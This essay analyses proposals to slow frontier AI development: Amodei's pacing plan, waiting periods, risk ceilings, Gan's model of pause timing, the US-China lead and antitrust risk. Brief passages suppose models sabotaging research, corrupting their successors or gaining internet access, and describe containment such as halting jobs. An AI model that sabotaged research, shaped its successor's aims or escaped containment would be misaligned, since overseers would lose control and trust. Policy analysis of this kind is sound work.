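The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is far more ambitious. It describes a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries check each other's compliance, and companies in several countries advance slowly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work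 (Axios' *First look*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter deal, also led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing used in training, track AI chips and outlaw dangerous research.

Amodei wants less time than that. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if companies used it to advance alignment. He rejected a pause in 2023 because researchers could learn too little from the models of the time. In his September essay, he compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he thinks current models are worth studying.

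His reason for rejecting a pause in 2023 applies best to experiments. Training researchers, drafting laws and building up auditors didn't require models that could deceive, and a pause would have given more time for all three.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. His September plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation, calling for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves its own successors, and government power to pace the frontier. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible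 and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. If China proved determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Neither man has a measurement to support his figure. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If alignment takes a decade, a short pause is much less useful unless it leads to a longer one.

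### Waiting periods, older models and risk ceilings

A waiting period is meant to slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. When a company finishes a significantly more capable model, it may test and sell the model but may not use it to improve the capabilities of future models until the period ends. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. Lifland's group estimates that such a rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

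In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a longer wait, under which companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research. This rule would slow research a lot if models improve quickly, but only a little if they improve slowly, because a nine-month-old model would then be almost as useful as a new one. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself therefore have little reason to object. The rule would also postpone the time when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own aims. The public would probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it, which would give everyone else more time to prepare.

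To enforce either rule, auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Exceptions for testing and safety research would be useful, but companies could abuse them.

Under a risk ceiling, the government would require the estimated chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period to stay below a limit. The estimate would be a weighted average of those made by several independent assessors with the same access as an employee. The ceiling wouldn't directly limit speed. A company that caught a model trying to corrupt its successor could withdraw that model, monitor its systems more closely or switch to a safer design, and would need to slow down only if those measures weren't enough.

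The AI Futures Project's example is a limit of 1% per company per month. That sounds strict, but three companies at the limit for 18 months would together create a 42% chance of catastrophe:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 0.42

If the slower pace stretched the same period to 30 months, the chance would rise to 60%. A monthly limit therefore permits more total risk the longer the dangerous period lasts. A limit on total risk would avoid this. For comparison, the group notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours.

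The bigger problem is that nobody knows how to measure such a risk. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could press for high ones. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei nonetheless prefers to block models until their safeguards catch up, because this rewards companies for building safer technology. Lifland's group now prefers to cap the compute used for AI research, which auditors can at least measure.

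### Whether the pauses so far went to safety

Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and may delay it further, to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

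A hundred people are only about 2% of Anthropic's staff, by the July count, but they are a large addition to a field whose dedicated workforce Olson put at a few hundred. Some of the time gained is therefore going to safety, though an unknown part is going to security and protection against misuse. Amodei gave no figure for compute.

The delay gains less time than its length suggests. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. Both could be right, since a company can lose customers when a product is late even if its researchers lose hardly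 any time. The staff working on that model still get six more weeks to prepare for it.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model to improve the capabilities of later models. Lifland's group expects that doing this throughout the takeoff period would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that does nearly all white-collar work by four weeks. Experimenting with a short wait can also show auditors where the rule is hard to apply, before much depends on it.

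Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced a delay in training its latest AI model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading can have many causes, but the rise gives executives less reason to assume that shareholders will oppose a modest delay.

OpenAI paused work in response to failures. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.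 According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes improve safety by containing a misaligned model, but they don't make it better aligned.

### When a pause should come

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses a model like the one in his work on compute to ask when a pause does the most good. The takeoff period again lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Part of the danger comes from running the current AI model and adds up month by month, and the rest comes from each advance to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger for every later model.

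A month's pause is worth

v = mA − w

where A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of running the current model for that month. At the start of the takeoff period, A is about 1.39, w is only 0.002, and m is 0.086 if safety research keeps its usual 5% of compute. The month then removes about 0.117 of hazard. If the company moves its research chips to safety, m rises to 0.186 and the month removes 0.255.

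The value of slowing capability research falls over time and turns negative around month 16. By then the current model is dangerous, and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. In Gan's scenario, half of the capability gain comes in the last three months, so a company that waits for obvious danger could easily miss the period when slowing down is useful.

The table shows a 12-month pause at the start, assuming the company then develops at the pace it would have without one. The 40% is again the AI Futures Project's judgment, and the 76% and 57% come from applying Gan's formula to his numbers.

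| What happens during the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Nobody learns anything about safety | 76% |
| All compute serves customers | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% of compute | 40% |
| Research compute moves to safety | 15% |

The AI Futures Project's simplest proposed pause, in which companies use all their compute to serve customers, is therefore a poor use of the time. The group chose it as a stopgap because it is easy to enforce. Even its 57% depends on some safety learning continuing without dedicated compute. A regulator who can check that research chips have moved to safety research could get far more from a pause of the same length.

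The AI Futures Project thinks time is more valuable late in the takeoff period, when smarter AI systems can help with alignment. Gan's results mostly favour an early start, as they did for safety compute. He also tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. In that case, starting a 12-month pause just after month nine works best, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for starting at once. Starting too early does little harm in this case, whereas in the basic scenario a pause that starts too late makes things worse.

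Month zero in the model is when AI first fully automates software engineering, so these results don't show that companies should pause today. In August, the AI Futures Project's members were confident that capability research should slow aggressively at roughly that point, but were divided on whether it should slow immediately. They all wanted trials to begin right away, partly because governments might not recognise the milestone until companies had passed it.

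### When faster development is safer

If running today's models is dangerous, developing the next ones more slowly leaves people exposed to that danger for longer. Gan takes this point from a 2026 paper by Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who separate the risk that builds up with time from the risk that comes with progress. Slowing down increases the risk that builds up with time and leaves the other unchanged, so faster development can lower the total risk.

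Suppose existing models carry a hazard of 0.01 a month, the steps to stronger models add 0.30 in total, and the hazard ends when the last step is complete. Completing the steps in 18 months gives a total hazard of 0.48, or a 38% chance of catastrophe. Waiting a year before starting raises the total to 0.60 and the chance to 45%. But if safety work during that year halves the later hazard, the total is 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36, and the chance falls to 30%.

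Gan finds the same pattern. If safety research achieves nothing, the AI Futures Project's compute floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 21-month limit on the age of research models raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows companies most near the end, when the models are most dangerous. (In his scenario, the limit has to be that long to delay development by a year.)

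An early pause can help even if nobody learns anything during it. The company's stock of chips keeps growing, so after a 12-month pause it passes through the dangerous stages faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. This holds only if going faster doesn't make each stage more dangerous. Many people worry that it would, with a dangerous burst of progress when a pause ends and companies turn their accumulated chips back to research.

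Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strongest against a late slowdown without safety work, and much weaker against an early pause that moves researchers and chips to alignment. It also depends on the danger largely ending once the most capable AI has arrived, so people who expect that AI to remain dangerous have less reason to hurry toward it.

### Rivals in China

An American slowdown can last only as long as the country's lead, unless China slows down too. The AI Futures Project put the lead at four to eight months in August, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers rely heavily on American methods and on training their models on the outputs of American ones, so their progress would slow too. *America First*, a newsletter article, starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model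 and asks whether the United States could slow down alone.

On these estimates, Amodei's "year or two" looks optimistic without a deal. Slowing for one year would use up the whole lead, and a second year would need Chinese cooperation or much tighter limits on China's progress. Anthropic argued earlier in 2026 that democracies must stay ahead and that compute is their greatest advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills meant to help restrain China, and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

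Racing might not preserve the American lead anyway, because American companies can't reliably keep a foreign government from stealing their models. China could obtain a superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the American lead could be larger when it mattered most. Anthropic's work on protecting its model weights therefore helps against both dangers.

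The limited lead can also conflict with a risk ceiling. Gan's scenario allows 30 months for development, with 18 months at full speed and 12 months of delay. The combined ceiling for all companies is a hazard of about 0.049 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would exceed that ceiling 57-fold, so companies must halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety research, so this would take about 17 months.

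If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both keep danger under the ceiling and prevent a rival from catching up. At half the assumed productivity, his version of the ceiling would delay development by 25 months, about twice the delay that the lead allows. A government would then have to accept more danger, let the rival catch up or reach an agreement with it.

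Gan finds a demanding policy that works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. A company puts all its compute into safety for a year. By then it has four times as many chips, so it can repeat its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half and keep the rest on safety. This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe at 69% productivity, but customers get no service for 30 months. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of safety work would be enough, and customers would keep part of their service after that.

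### Legal authority and antitrust law

The American government has already delayed access to models without a law written for that purpose. Nolan reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures concerned who could use finished models, so they don't show that officials could stop a company from training a model or using one in its own research.

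The AI Futures Project thinks some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, as might an agency with the power to compel audits. Amodei suggests legislation that would let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said before his party's November victory that AI regulation would be a top priority, but a bill would still need the support of the Senate and probably the president. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further, which could save time because some states may act before Congress.

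Companies also face legal risks if they agree to slow down together. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

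The suit's claims are unproven, but even a weak case can make executives more cautious about discussing a slowdown. A company that delays its own model without consulting anyone runs much less antitrust risk, and so do companies that follow a government rule. Antitrust law therefore mainly hinders voluntary agreements among companies, which are otherwise the quickest way to slow several of them at once.

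### The benefits people would wait for

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay would lead to many deaths.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a slowdown that postpones it by a year would result in 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's 8 billion people. If that year also lowers the risk of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points, the delay saves more lives than it loses, even without counting future generations. Someone who puts the whole extinction risk at 0.1% should therefore reject the delay, while someone who puts it at 5% should accept it if safety work during that year removes at least a tenth of the risk.

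Slowing research also costs less when customers keep the models they already have. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that the economy would still grow extremely fast under the slowdown in *AI 2040*, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

### Slowing down only past a threshold

Fist and colleagues, in their report for the Institute for Progress, propose a middle course between pausing immediately and continuing at full speed. Under their proposed thresholds, companies would have incentives to redirect compute and staff only once they had automated research in dangerous ways. If progress stalls before the thresholds, society loses almost nothing. If progress reaches them, the compute and staff are supposed to move to work that makes the slowdown worthwhile.

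The plan depends on recognising the threshold in time. Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about one such threshold, and Gan's results suggest that a late slowdown can be worse than none. In the safest version, companies would set the thresholds low, name in advance the staff and computing power they would move, and test the arrangement before they needed it, as Anthropic is doing with its 14-day wait.
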